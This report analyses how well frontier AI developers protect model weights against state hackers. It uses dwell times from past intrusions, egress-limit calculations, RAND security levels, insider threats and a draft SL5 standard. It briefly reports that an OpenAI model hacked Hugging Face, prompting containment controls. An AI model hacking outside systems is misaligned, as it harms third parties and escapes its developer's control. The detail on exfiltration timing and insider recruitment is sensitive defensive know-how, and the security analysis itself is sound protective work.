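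*China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes research that traces a three-year operation by Volt Typhoon against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The three years cover the whole operation, so the group may have spent much less time in any one network.

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, breaks into telecommunications companies. It kept access to one victim for more than three years, according to research by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, reported by CyberScoop. A joint advisory from several governments, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, dates related activity back to at least 2021.

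The American company F5 makes equipment and software that direct and protect traffic to large organisations' applications. On 9 August 2025, it learned that state attackers had broken in and taken source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. F5 admitted the attackers had "long-term, persistent access" but did not say when the intrusion began, as The Stack pointed out. People F5 had briefed said it began in late 2023, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025). They said the intruders got in through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against the company's advice to customers. People familiar with the matter blamed Chinese state hackers, but a Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

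One of those people added that the intruders then did almost nothing for more than a year. Many companies delete their logs after about a year because storing them is expensive, so if an intruder waits that long, the logs of the break-in may already be deleted.

The F5 intruders reportedly used a back door called BRICKSTORM, which had also turned up at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, who work for Mandiant and its parent company, Google, found in *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025) that intruders in this campaign went unnoticed for 393 days on average. The researchers suspect that groups linked to China were responsible. F5 hired Mandiant to investigate its breach, so the average may already include F5's case, which shouldn't count as separate evidence.

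### The dwell times side by side

| Intrusion | Dwell time | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | Up to about six months | The start of the whole campaign, which is approximate |
| Stuxnet | At least a year | The first release traced to its starting points, in June 2009; an older version was in circulation by November 2007 |
| SolarWinds, the company | About 23 months | SolarWinds' own investigation, which gives the latest likely start |
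| SolarWinds' customers | About six months | An estimate for a typical victim, from the dates of the updates |
| XZ Utils | About 15 months | The time from Jia Tan gaining control of the code; the back door lasted under five weeks |
| Microsoft's email service, 2023 | About a month | The first known access; older logs no longer existed |
| Microsoft's staff email, 2023 to 2024 | About seven weeks | Microsoft's own account |
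| Ding at Google | About 19 months | The time from the first upload, since Ding had legitimate access from the start |
| F5 | About 20 months | Anonymous sources for the start, F5 for the end |
| BRICKSTORM campaign | 393 days on average | Mandiant's investigations |
| Salt Typhoon, one victim | More than three years | Cisco Talos |
| Volt Typhoon, some victims | At least five years | American agencies |

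Most of these intruders had access for months, and several had it for more than a year. But the table overrepresents long intrusions, because they make news and lead to detailed investigations, while few people hear of a break-in that a company stopped on the first day.

### Why Mandiant's yearly figure is so much shorter

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the break-ins the company investigated in 2025. That figure covers every kind of attacker, so applying it to a state attacker would badly underestimate the time available for theft.

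Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. The victim first learned of the break-in from the attackers in 44% of the ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) contrasts criminal groups, which want immediate impact, with spies and insiders, who try to stay as long as possible.

Criminal break-ins that are discovered quickly lower the overall median stay, however long spies remain. If seven of nine break-ins are ransomware attacks discovered within two weeks, the median is under two weeks even if the other two lasted for years. Mandiant gives a median of 122 days for espionage alone, and the same figure for North Korean IT workers.

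The 393 days for BRICKSTORM is still much longer than 122 days, partly because it is an average and the 122 days is a median. A few very long intrusions can raise an average a lot. For example, intrusions of 60, 122 and 997 days have a median of 122 days and an average of 393. The attackers behind BRICKSTORM are also unusually stealthy, and hide in network equipment that ordinary security programs can't monitor. Their figure is probably the better guide to how long a state would stay inside an AI developer it had made a priority.

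### Intrusions that nobody finds

Even the espionage figures are probably too low. Dwell time can be measured only after somebody discovers an intrusion, so these statistics leave out the intrusions that nobody ever finds. If half of all espionage intrusions were never discovered, a median of 122 days among the rest would mean that victims find only a quarter of all intrusions within 122 days.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, argued in the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most state attacks are never detected. Ladish's evidence was that most of the targets in leaked NSA records have never appeared in public reports. This is good evidence that most such attacks are never made public, but some victims may have detected the attacks without reporting them.

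Missing logs also make intrusions appear shorter than they were. Yoder and colleagues found that in many BRICKSTORM cases the victim no longer had records from the start of the intrusion. Companies often keep logs for only 90 days, according to Kutscher. Investigators then have to date the intrusion from the earliest surviving trace, which may be much later than the actual start.

However, an intruder may spend only part of a long dwell time stealing. The SolarWinds intruders, for example, were inside FireEye for months but active for only a few hours at a time. Much of a long stay is also spent finding the target and getting access to it. The time that matters for stealing weights runs from reaching them to being discovered, and none of the published figures measure that directly.

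### How long copying would take

Frontier models are terabytes in size, which RAND counts as an advantage for the defender. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a hypothetical 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits.

| Rate at which data can leave | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Comparison with past intrusions |
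|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours | Shorter than every dwell time above |
| 10 megabits per second | About 18.5 days | Longer than Mandiant's overall median, but much shorter than its median for espionage |
| 100 kilobits per second | About 5 years | Longer than nearly every known intrusion, and about as long as Volt Typhoon's longest |

These times assume that the thief uses all the available capacity without a break. But the developer's own traffic would take up some of it, and a careful thief would copy more slowly to avoid attention.

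An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. At the fastest of the three rates, the defender would have to notice and react within an afternoon, which no victim in the table did. At the slowest, an intruder who stayed for 23 months, as one did at SolarWinds, would have copied less than 40% of the file. Since a partial copy is worth much less than a full one, interrupting the copying would prevent most of the harm.

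At the middle rate, 10 megabits per second, how much a thief could copy depends heavily on how soon the intrusion is detected. In 2023, the State Department noticed intruders in its email within about two days, enough time to copy about 11% of the file. The Commerce Department learned of its intruders after 17 days, by which time a thief could have copied 92%. The Russian group that broke into Microsoft's email was there for seven weeks, about a month longer than it would take to copy the whole file.

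Copying a 2-terabyte model would take longer than the 122-day median stay for espionage intruders only if the developer limited outgoing data to less than about 1.5 megabits per second, which is slow even for a home internet connection. For copying to take longer than the average stay in the BRICKSTORM campaign, the limit would have to be about 470 kilobits per second.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on language models and data compression, explains the appeal of limiting how much data can leave a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever attack vector they used. Most other defences work against particular attack vectors, which a developer has to anticipate, but an egress limit also works against zero-days.

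That guarantee applies only to the connections the limit covers. The limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, and it fails if the intruder gains control of the equipment that enforces it.

### What states have taken before

States have already stolen data on this scale. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35, an American fighter aircraft then in development, during break-ins in 2007 and 2008. Former officials told the newspaper that the attacks appeared to come from China, and that the intruders could not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection.

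Ladish explains that many companies worked on the F-35, so the attackers could start with the less secure ones and use them to reach others. Fewer companies hold an AI developer's weights, though several cloud providers may still have copies. Ladish also describes a Chinese fighter as a copy of the F-35 that used much of the stolen material. The two aircraft look alike, but that doesn't show how much the stolen data helped.

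If the intruders took three terabytes over two years, the average rate was under 400 kilobits per second. Nobody has published how the transfers were spread over that time, and the intruders may have taken most of the data in a few bursts. But even at that average rate, two years would have been long enough to copy more data than the hypothetical model contains.

The theft of designs for the C-17, a military transport plane made by Boeing, was much smaller. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 to conspiring with two hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft. Su told the hackers whom to target and which files to take. In a report that American investigators obtained, the hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17, totaling 65 gigabytes. They were describing their own success, so these figures may be too high.

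| | C-17 files | Hypothetical 2-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 65 gigabytes | 2,000 gigabytes |
| Time to copy at 10 megabits per second | About 14 hours | About 18.5 days |
| Time to copy at 100 kilobits per second | About 60 days | About 5 years |

A cap that would delay the theft of a model for weeks would therefore have let the C-17 files out overnight. Egress limits protect weights much better than they protect smaller secrets, such as training methods, which AI developers also want to keep secret.

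The aircraft thefts also suggest how long attackers will keep trying to steal a technology that a state wants to use itself. The conspiracy Su admitted to ran for more than five years, from 2008 to 2014. The thieves needed someone who understood aircraft to choose among an enormous number of files, whereas a thief who reaches an AI developer's weights already knows which file to take.

### Which developers say they limit outgoing data

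Anthropic has made the clearest public statement about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for this purpose, and the company's security systems can block unusual traffic. Anthropic called the controls more experimental than the other measures it introduced at the time, and a step towards air gaps, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

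Anthropic expected that its limits would in time be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems. This implies that they were not yet low enough in May 2025. The company did not publish the rates, so outsiders can't compare them with the dwell times above. It also did not design its wider protections to stop states that specifically target it.

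OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a different control, which blocks outgoing connections from its research systems by default and allows only approved ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a similar rule for internal systems and added that OpenAI had put parts of its infrastructure behind air gaps. Blocking by default restricts where data can go but not how much, so if an intruder takes over an approved connection, only an egress limit, which caps the volume of outgoing data, slows the theft.

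In August 2026, after one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its isolation further. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls that should keep a single compromised program or service from reaching the internet. OpenAI designed these controls mainly to contain its own models, but they should also hinder a human intruder. The announcement does not mention a cap on how much data can leave the network.

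### What egress limits cost, and how much they are worth

Isolation can slow research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements. It had to check research tasks one by one before restarting them, and many involving its newest model were still on hold when it made the announcement. OpenAI changed many things at once, so the delays can't be attributed to any single measure, but a strict egress limit would cause some of the same trouble. Researchers move data between sites all the time, and every large transfer would need an exception or a long wait.

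A cap also restricts what customers can receive. Suppose each user gets 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. A data centre limited to 100 kilobits per second could then serve only about 60 people at once, and one limited to 10 megabits per second about 6,000. A popular chatbot has to serve far more people than that. Sending images and video would reduce these numbers further.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The strongest model would give only very short answers to questions from a weaker one, which would write the full reply to the customer. This might work for some tasks, but customers pay for the strongest model because they want its full answers.

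Anthropic found that introducing limits on outbound data improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems. This benefit does not depend on how low the cap is. A company that knows its normal traffic can also investigate a steady unexplained flow long before a whole model has been copied.

Experts disagree about how much protection remains against a determined state. Anthropic is fairly optimistic about limits in the long run, while some experts RAND interviewed thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Research on compression, including *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), has weakened the protection that a model's size gives. Developers may also learn to build equally capable models with fewer weights, and a model half the size takes half as long to copy.

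The case for strict limits is strongest for models that a developer keeps for its own use. Those models have no customers to serve, so a low cap disrupts less, though it would still delay the developer's researchers. A state also can't copy these models' abilities through distillation. For a model that serves millions of people, the cap has to be so high that it gives the defender hours or days to respond, which helps only if somebody is watching the traffic and has the authority to cut it off.

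## Which security level would have stopped each intrusion

RAND lists dozens of measures for protecting model weights, including egress limits. Comparing these measures with past intrusions gives a rough idea of how much security each victim would have needed. That amount depends heavily on whether the aim is to block the route the intruders used or to keep the same intruders out altogether.

### What each level adds

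SL1 is ordinary good practice. Employees get only the access their role needs, log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and install software updates within about a month.

SL2 requires anyone who works with the weights, or with code that affects their security, to log in with a physical security key, which is much harder to phish than a code sent by text message. The weights stay on servers and off laptops. The security team either prevents stray copies or regularly searches the network for them, and it logs every sensitive action in a record nobody can edit. RAND warns that insiders remain one of the biggest risks at this level, because the SL2 measures are not designed to stop them.

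At SL3, the defender assumes that the attacker is already inside, as an employee or someone posing as one. Even authorised researchers can't open the weight file directly. They work through an interface that returns only certain results, through a system that lets very little data out, or in a sealed room with no network connection. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 researchers can each take out one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 167 years to steal a hypothetical 2-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 40 months. They would need only four months if a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size were good enough, and RAND advises developers to assume that it might be.

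SL3 also adds an insider threat programme. The company checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

SL3 also calls for two independent security layers. A layer is independent only if it should still hold when all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight.

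At SL4, the most important protections move from software into hardware, because states may know of many software flaws that nobody else does. The weights are kept in a physically separate setup, and the hardware limits how much data can leave. RAND's example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year, so a full copy would take 20 years. The weights stay encrypted in memory while the model runs, and only code that the company has audited can use them. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state attackers, and it can veto product decisions.

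At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built, tamper-proof devices that can run the model but can't release its weights. All software and hardware comes from the developer or from an extremely reliable source, such as one that national security agencies recommend. Nobody works with the system alone, and staff never connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault.

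### Matching the cases to the levels

RAND used several of these cases to illustrate attack vectors, but it did not grade the victims' defences or say which security level would have stopped each intrusion. The level given below for each case is therefore a judgement. It is the lowest level with a measure that would probably have blocked the intruders' route if the victim had protected its secrets the way RAND wants developers to protect weights.

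| Intrusion | Likely attacker | Decisive weakness | Measure that addresses it | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test account, 2023 | OC4 | A password alone opened an account that led to staff email | A second proof of identity for all accounts with sensitive access | SL1 |
| Saudi recruits at Twitter, 2015 | OC4, through insiders | An engineer could see private data that the job did not require | Regular removal of access that people don't need | SL2 |
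| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | OC4 | An old key still worked, and on the wrong kind of account | Constant checks of critical security settings | SL2 |
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | OC4 | Control of an engineer's computer was enough to copy the code | Interfaces that let staff use data without copying it | SL3 |
| Ding at Google, 2022 to 2023 | OC3 | An employee could copy confidential files to a personal account | The same interfaces, and an insider threat programme | SL3 |
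| North Korean remote workers | OC3 to OC4 | Employers did not establish whom they were hiring | Background checks on every employee | SL3 |
| SolarWinds' customers, 2020 | Between OC4 and OC5 | A trusted program with broad access contained a back door | Separate storage for the weights, and only reviewed programs near them | SL4 |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Unknown; OC4 if a state | A stranger controlled code that other programs load automatically | Proof of how each program and its components were built | SL4 |
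| Equipment intercepted by the NSA | OC4 | The buyer did not detect changes made during delivery | Audits of hardware, and automatic checks before it joins the network | SL4 |
| Stuxnet | OC5 | Something from outside reached the isolated computers | A ban on connecting outside devices | SL5 |
| Crypto AG | OC5 | Buyers could not tell that the maker had weakened the design | Hardware made in-house or vetted by an extremely reliable source | SL5 |

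SL3 and the levels below it include a suitable measure against six of the eleven routes, although states were probably behind five of those six operations. State attackers often get in through weaknesses that a criminal could have used.

### The placements that are hardest to defend

Google could have limited its login code to the team that worked on it, as SL2 requires, but the Aurora intruders reportedly targeted that team's computers directly. An SL3 interface would have stopped them from copying weights this way, but it would not have stopped them from copying code, because programmers have to read it.

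Ding's case has a similar problem. An SL3 system would have made it very hard for him to take weights, but he took documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate five-level scale for protecting training methods and similar knowledge, and identified 44 attack vectors for it.

SL3 could arguably have stopped the SolarWinds intrusion, because at that level RAND calls for any supplier whose code can reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. But a customer checking SolarWinds' security would have had to find intruders that SolarWinds itself missed for about 23 months. SL3 could even have made things worse. RAND shortens the deadlines for software updates at each level, and by SL3 servers have to install critical ones within seven days, so a company that kept Orion up to date would have installed the back door sooner. SL4 is a safer answer, mainly because it keeps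 the weights physically apart from programs like Orion, whereas a security review of Orion might well have missed the back door.

The Internal Revenue Service avoided the most serious harm by keeping its SolarWinds Orion server off the internet. That is much simpler than anything at SL4, yet RAND's lists for the lower levels include firewalls without explicitly requiring this step. A simple measure that suits a particular system can sometimes protect it from an intrusion as well as a much higher security level would.

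XZ Utils would have passed at SL3, which allows "highly trusted and well-established" outside code near the weights. At SL4, RAND asks for proof of how software was built, under a public specification called SLSA. This might have exposed the back door, because the packaged release differed from the public source code. However, the specification does not cover the other packages a program relies on, so somebody has to check each one separately, and in a hurry they could miss an indirect link like the one between the login program and XZ. The SL5 rule on suppliers would probably be needed to keep out a maintainer who hid the whole back door in the public code.

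The SL2 placement for the signing key applies to Microsoft, which could have checked its own keys and settings, and not to its customers, who couldn't. An AI developer that stored weights with such a provider would want the SL4 arrangement, in which the key that decrypts the weights exists only inside protected hardware and a forged login can't release it. Nobody knows how the intruders got the signing key, so we can't say which level would have prevented that theft.

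Stuxnet got into Natanz despite an air gap, so an air gap alone is not enough for SL5. Isolation is also hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks detect unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. At SL4 the developer removes or seals USB ports, which would have blocked Stuxnet's most likely carrier. SL5 is the better choice here because Natanz needed contractors to maintain its machinery, and contractors bring their own equipment. SL5 forbids outside equipment even in an emergency, though a plant that depended on outside firms might have been unable to comply.

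Crypto AG is the least certain entry. At SL3, a buyer avoids hardware companies that others have accused of espionage. That would have helped only once the accusations were known. An SL4 audit might have found the weakness, but the NSA had helped design the machines to look sound. SL5 relies on someone trustworthy who knows more than the buyer, and many of the company's customers probably had no such person to ask.

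### Why blocking one route is not enough

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Nevo, RAND's lead author, whether better security would have prevented the SolarWinds operation. He replied that "every specific attack is preventable" and that the difficulty is the number of different things an attacker can try.

The Microsoft test account shows how large this gap can be. An SL1 measure would have stopped the Russian intruders from logging in with a guessed password. But they worked for the agency that had spent more than a year preparing the SolarWinds operation, and that agency would be unlikely to give up after one failed login. If the table gave the level needed to keep each attacker out by every route, nearly every state operation in it would be at SL4 or SL5.

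If an attacker has ten independent ways into a company, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 89%. If the company closes one of them completely, the chance falls only to about 87%. Attackers who lose access also keep trying, as the group with Microsoft's signing key did.

Simple measures are still worth having because they are cheap, stop less capable attackers, and force a state to try something harder, which takes time and risks discovery. But protection against a persistent state depends more on measures that work whatever route it takes, such as egress limits, fewer people with access, and independent layers. If each independent layer has a 10% chance of failing, two will both fail 1% of the time, and four will all fail 0.01% of the time.

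Those figures hold only if the layers are independent. If there is a 2% chance that one flaw defeats all of them, adding layers cannot bring the risk below 2%. The SolarWinds intruders forged proof of identity at some victims, which would defeat every layer that relied on the same login system. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that layered defence works well against someone with one or two zero-days, but is much harder to sustain against a state with 50 or 100. This is the main reason for asking for eight layers at SL5.

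### A contained intrusion: Cloudflare, November 2023

Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites and speeds them up, limited the damage from an intrusion that it attributes to a state. Its case is a useful test of whether measures below SL4 can do more than block a single route of attack. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas give the company's account in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*.

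In October 2023, an attacker stole Cloudflare credentials from Okta, a company that manages logins for its customers. Cloudflare meant to replace all of them but missed four out of thousands, because staff wrongly thought those four were unused. On 14 November the intruders began testing where they could get in. A day later they were reading Cloudflare's internal wiki and its database of software bugs, and they soon created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's.

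On 22 November they secured lasting access to the server behind these services and moved on to source code. They looked at 120 of nearly 12,000 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left the company, so it assumed they had.

The next day the intruders added one of the stolen accounts to a group of administrators. An automated alert went off two minutes later, and Cloudflare disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alert. The last trace of the intruders dates from the following morning.

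According to Prince and colleagues, the intruders tried to get into many other systems and failed each time. Cloudflare found no evidence that they had reached its global network, customer databases or AI models. It credits its access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys for this. Cloudflare sells some of these tools, so it had a reason to praise them, but CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

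The attackers got in through four forgotten credentials, which the regular clean-up of access at SL2 should have caught. Physical security keys did not help at this first step because the credentials belonged to programs, not people. The damage stayed limited because access to the wiki did not give the attackers access to everything else. RAND asks for this kind of separation, known as "zero trust", from SL1 onwards and makes it stricter at each level. Cloudflare therefore seems to have contained a state group with measures at roughly SL2 or SL3, which is some evidence against the view that only the highest levels matter.

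The evidence is limited, though. The intruders had only nine days before they triggered an alert by making a conspicuous change. Most of what they read was about how Cloudflare runs and protects its network, which suggests they were still preparing. Cloudflare took that possibility seriously enough to replace more than 5,000 credentials and examine almost 4,900 systems. It even replaced the equipment in a new Brazilian data centre that the intruders had failed to enter.

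They also got source code, which the Aurora intruders had wanted too. Cloudflare could treat this as a minor loss because it doesn't consider its code especially secret, but the same intrusion would have been a disaster if the 76 repositories had contained model weights.

### Insiders who work for a state

RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders who have a lot of access but few resources, such as a disgruntled engineer or, roughly, Ding. An insider working for an intelligence agency would also have the agency's money, training and zero-days, and might use one of those zero-days to get past the interface that is meant to prevent copying.

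An agency can also plant an insider by having someone apply for a job. RAND's experts gave this method scores that correspond to a chance of success of up to 20% for OC3 attackers, 40% to 60% for OC4 and more than 80% for OC5. Background checks at SL3 may catch a false identity, but an agency that trains people for years can pick someone with a real career and a clean record.

Recruiting an existing employee can be easier than it sounds, because the recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a state. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a recruiter might approach an employee who wants AI companies to be more open and say the information is for a journalist. The recruiter may first ask for a small favour that seems harmless, then threaten to reveal it unless the employee does more.

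Nevo also doubted that the head of an AI company could name 50 employees who were each at least 98% likely not to steal the weights. At 98% each, the chance that at least one of the 50 would steal them is about 64%. For 20 people, the most that RAND would allow to copy the weights at SL3, it is about 33%. SL3 also requires other people to approve each copy, which lowers the risk considerably, but a state could recruit two of the 20 or take over a colleague's account.

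The measures at SL4 seem designed with state-run insiders in mind. Even two people working together cannot get to the weights without further approval, and changes to the code that controls access are delayed, for example by 24 hours, so that others can object. People with direct access go through a programme modelled on the one for American staff who handle nuclear weapons, if possible with help from counterintelligence agencies. An AI developer worried about state-run insiders should therefore not treat SL3 as enough, even though its definition mentions "insider threats".

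### Where the experts disagreed

The experts RAND consulted disagreed only about details at SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about which measures would work at all. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures are enough against every attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Nevo considers both extremes wrong. The interview with Rodriguez and Harris includes a stronger version of the optimistic view, that standard industry practice is enough against any state. Nevo thought the evidence clearly ruled this out, and the intrusions at Microsoft and at SolarWinds' customers support him. But these cases don't refute the experts who think SL3 is enough, because SL3 requires much more than standard practice and no victim in the table is known to have had a complete SL3 system at the time.

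Against the pessimists, Nevo pointed out that states have sometimes wanted particular information and failed to get it. This is a fair point, though outsiders rarely learn how hard a state tried, and the pessimists can reply that the most successful operations stay secret. Public evidence can't prove either side right, but a middle position seems the most reasonable. Better security reduces the number of attackers who can succeed and the chance that each one does, though that chance never reaches zero.

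The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They argued even more heatedly about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, and others considered useless and very disruptive.

RAND's example for SL4 shows why people disagree about how burdensome a limit on outgoing data would be. For a 2-terabyte model, a limit of 5% of the model's size per year allows about 25 kilobits per second, enough to serve about 16 users at once at 50 tokens per second each. A company could serve more people by running many separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but a thief who controlled several setups could take a different part of the weights from each. RAND says the right threshold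 needs more research.

Experts overwhelmingly agreed that a company needs modern, well-run basic systems before anything more advanced will work, and many stressed this independently. They also overwhelmingly agreed that keeping weights encrypted while the model runs would be a major improvement, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

### Why SL5 was out of reach in 2024

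RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, mainly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Companies have long used tamper-proof devices to hold secret keys, which are tiny. A device for model weights would have to hold terabytes, run the model at a useful speed and work with many other such devices. RAND knew of no device that could do this. RAND also left unresolved how a developer could adjust a model inside one without giving a thief a way to reconstruct the weights from the results.

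Even the AI chips that could keep data encrypted while in use did not protect it from someone with physical access to them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that usually nobody audited these chips' built-in software. SL5 would require a developer to replace or verify that software and the many outside packages that AI tools use.

A developer could come closer to stopping the most capable attackers by cutting a model off from the outside world, but then it couldn't sell online access to the model. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with Nevo and a co-author, Dan Lahav, reports that protecting internet-connected models from these attackers was not feasible, and that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn that goal into specific requirements.

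## How well AI developers are protected at the end of 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 to stop standard state operations. If the report is right, a state that made either company a priority could, in RAND's view, get through that company's defences.

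### What the reviews found

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment. Outlets in several countries repeated the story within two days, but they relied on the Financial Times, so their articles are not separate evidence.

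Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how both developers protect themselves, said the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former official who led the government's response to SolarWinds, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their own warnings about AI.

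Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, because many SL3 measures are hard to see from outside, such as limits on how many people can copy the weights and rules about who must approve copying. But an outside reviewer can miss gaps as easily as protections. For example, an outside review would probably not have found Microsoft's old signing key or forgotten test account.

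The claim that Anthropic is below SL4 is much firmer, because the company has more or less said so. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that bar. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, though it may have legal reasons not to promise too much.

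The exclusion of sophisticated insiders could also explain a rating slightly below SL3, because RAND expects SL3 to protect against insiders. But the wording does not exclude every state operation, and Anthropic presumably expects to stop simple methods, such as the password guessing that let Russian intelligence into Microsoft.

There is less public evidence about OpenAI, and it comes mainly from the two unnamed sources and Rosen. An older report, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, similarly found that neither existing data centres nor AI developers could prevent a state from stealing weights.

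### What developers promise

Most frontier developers publish a framework that sets out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. The table lists the main security commitments of four companies as of 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

| Developer | Commitment | What it covers against states |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do | SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research |
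| OpenAI | A "high" standard of security for models with high capability; a halt to development at "critical" capability until it has defined suitable controls | Names no RAND level |
| Meta | Access for only a few experts to its most dangerous models, with protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | No specific promise |
| xAI | Enough security to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | Nothing |

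None of the four promised to protect its existing models from a state. Google DeepMind came closest, but it presented its levels as recommendations for the whole industry and argued that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. This argument has some merit, because if three companies have equally capable models, a thief needs to get into only one. But each company can also use it as a reason to wait for the others.

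xAI's promise is weaker than Google DeepMind's but easier to check, because it names the attacker. Meta's is the hardest to check, since Meta decides what is commercially practicable.

### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and people from data centre companies. OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head of security at Anthropic contributed, although the draft states that contributing does not imply endorsement.

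The draft assumes an attacker at OC5, the top of RAND's scale of attacker capability, and is mainly for developers whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. Such a model may be worth more inside the company than on sale, so the developer can forgo sales and cut it off from the internet, which isn't possible for a public chatbot.

The design has two layers. Researchers work on a network that can link several sites but has no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the weights. Each enclave has to fit in one facility and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, so engineers can't experiment interactively there. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Experiments that AI models write and run take place on the wider network,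 outside the enclaves.

The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors at each entrance, no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. Staff fall into five tiers based on what they can access. Only top-tier staff may enter without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. The company rescreens them every 13 months. Staff in the middle tier and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Rules like these would have covered Linwei Ding's offer from a Beijing company, though he might have kept quiet about it.

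Several things the draft calls for are not available yet:

| What SL5 needs | Where it stood in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI chips that protect the weights even from the computer they are installed in | Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on that computer's main processor, and chip makers do not promise to withstand physical attacks |
| A way to stop permitted operations from leaking data when someone combines them | A research design and an untested alternative |
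| Vetting that can deal with trained spies | A private imitation of government clearance, which the draft considers inherently limited |
| Reliable detection of malicious material in training data | An unsolved research problem |
| Network links between distant sites that a state cannot break | Uncertain, even with two encryption devices from different makers |

The last of these could be the most burdensome. Developers may want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites can't connect directly, so the data would have to travel on physical media. According to the draft, this might make such training infeasible.

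The standard is also far from finished. It covers only the requirements that take longest to prepare, and each developer decides how much data may leave an enclave. The developer's own security chief would certify the buildings, and the draft lists as an open question whether that provides meaningful assurance. The standard is best read as a plan, since nobody has yet shown that a system built this way would keep out an OC5 attacker.

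### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Even if a developer protects its weights perfectly, the knowledge of how to make them could still leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may fit in a few lines of code or one sentence. Experts at their workshop observed that even the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call.

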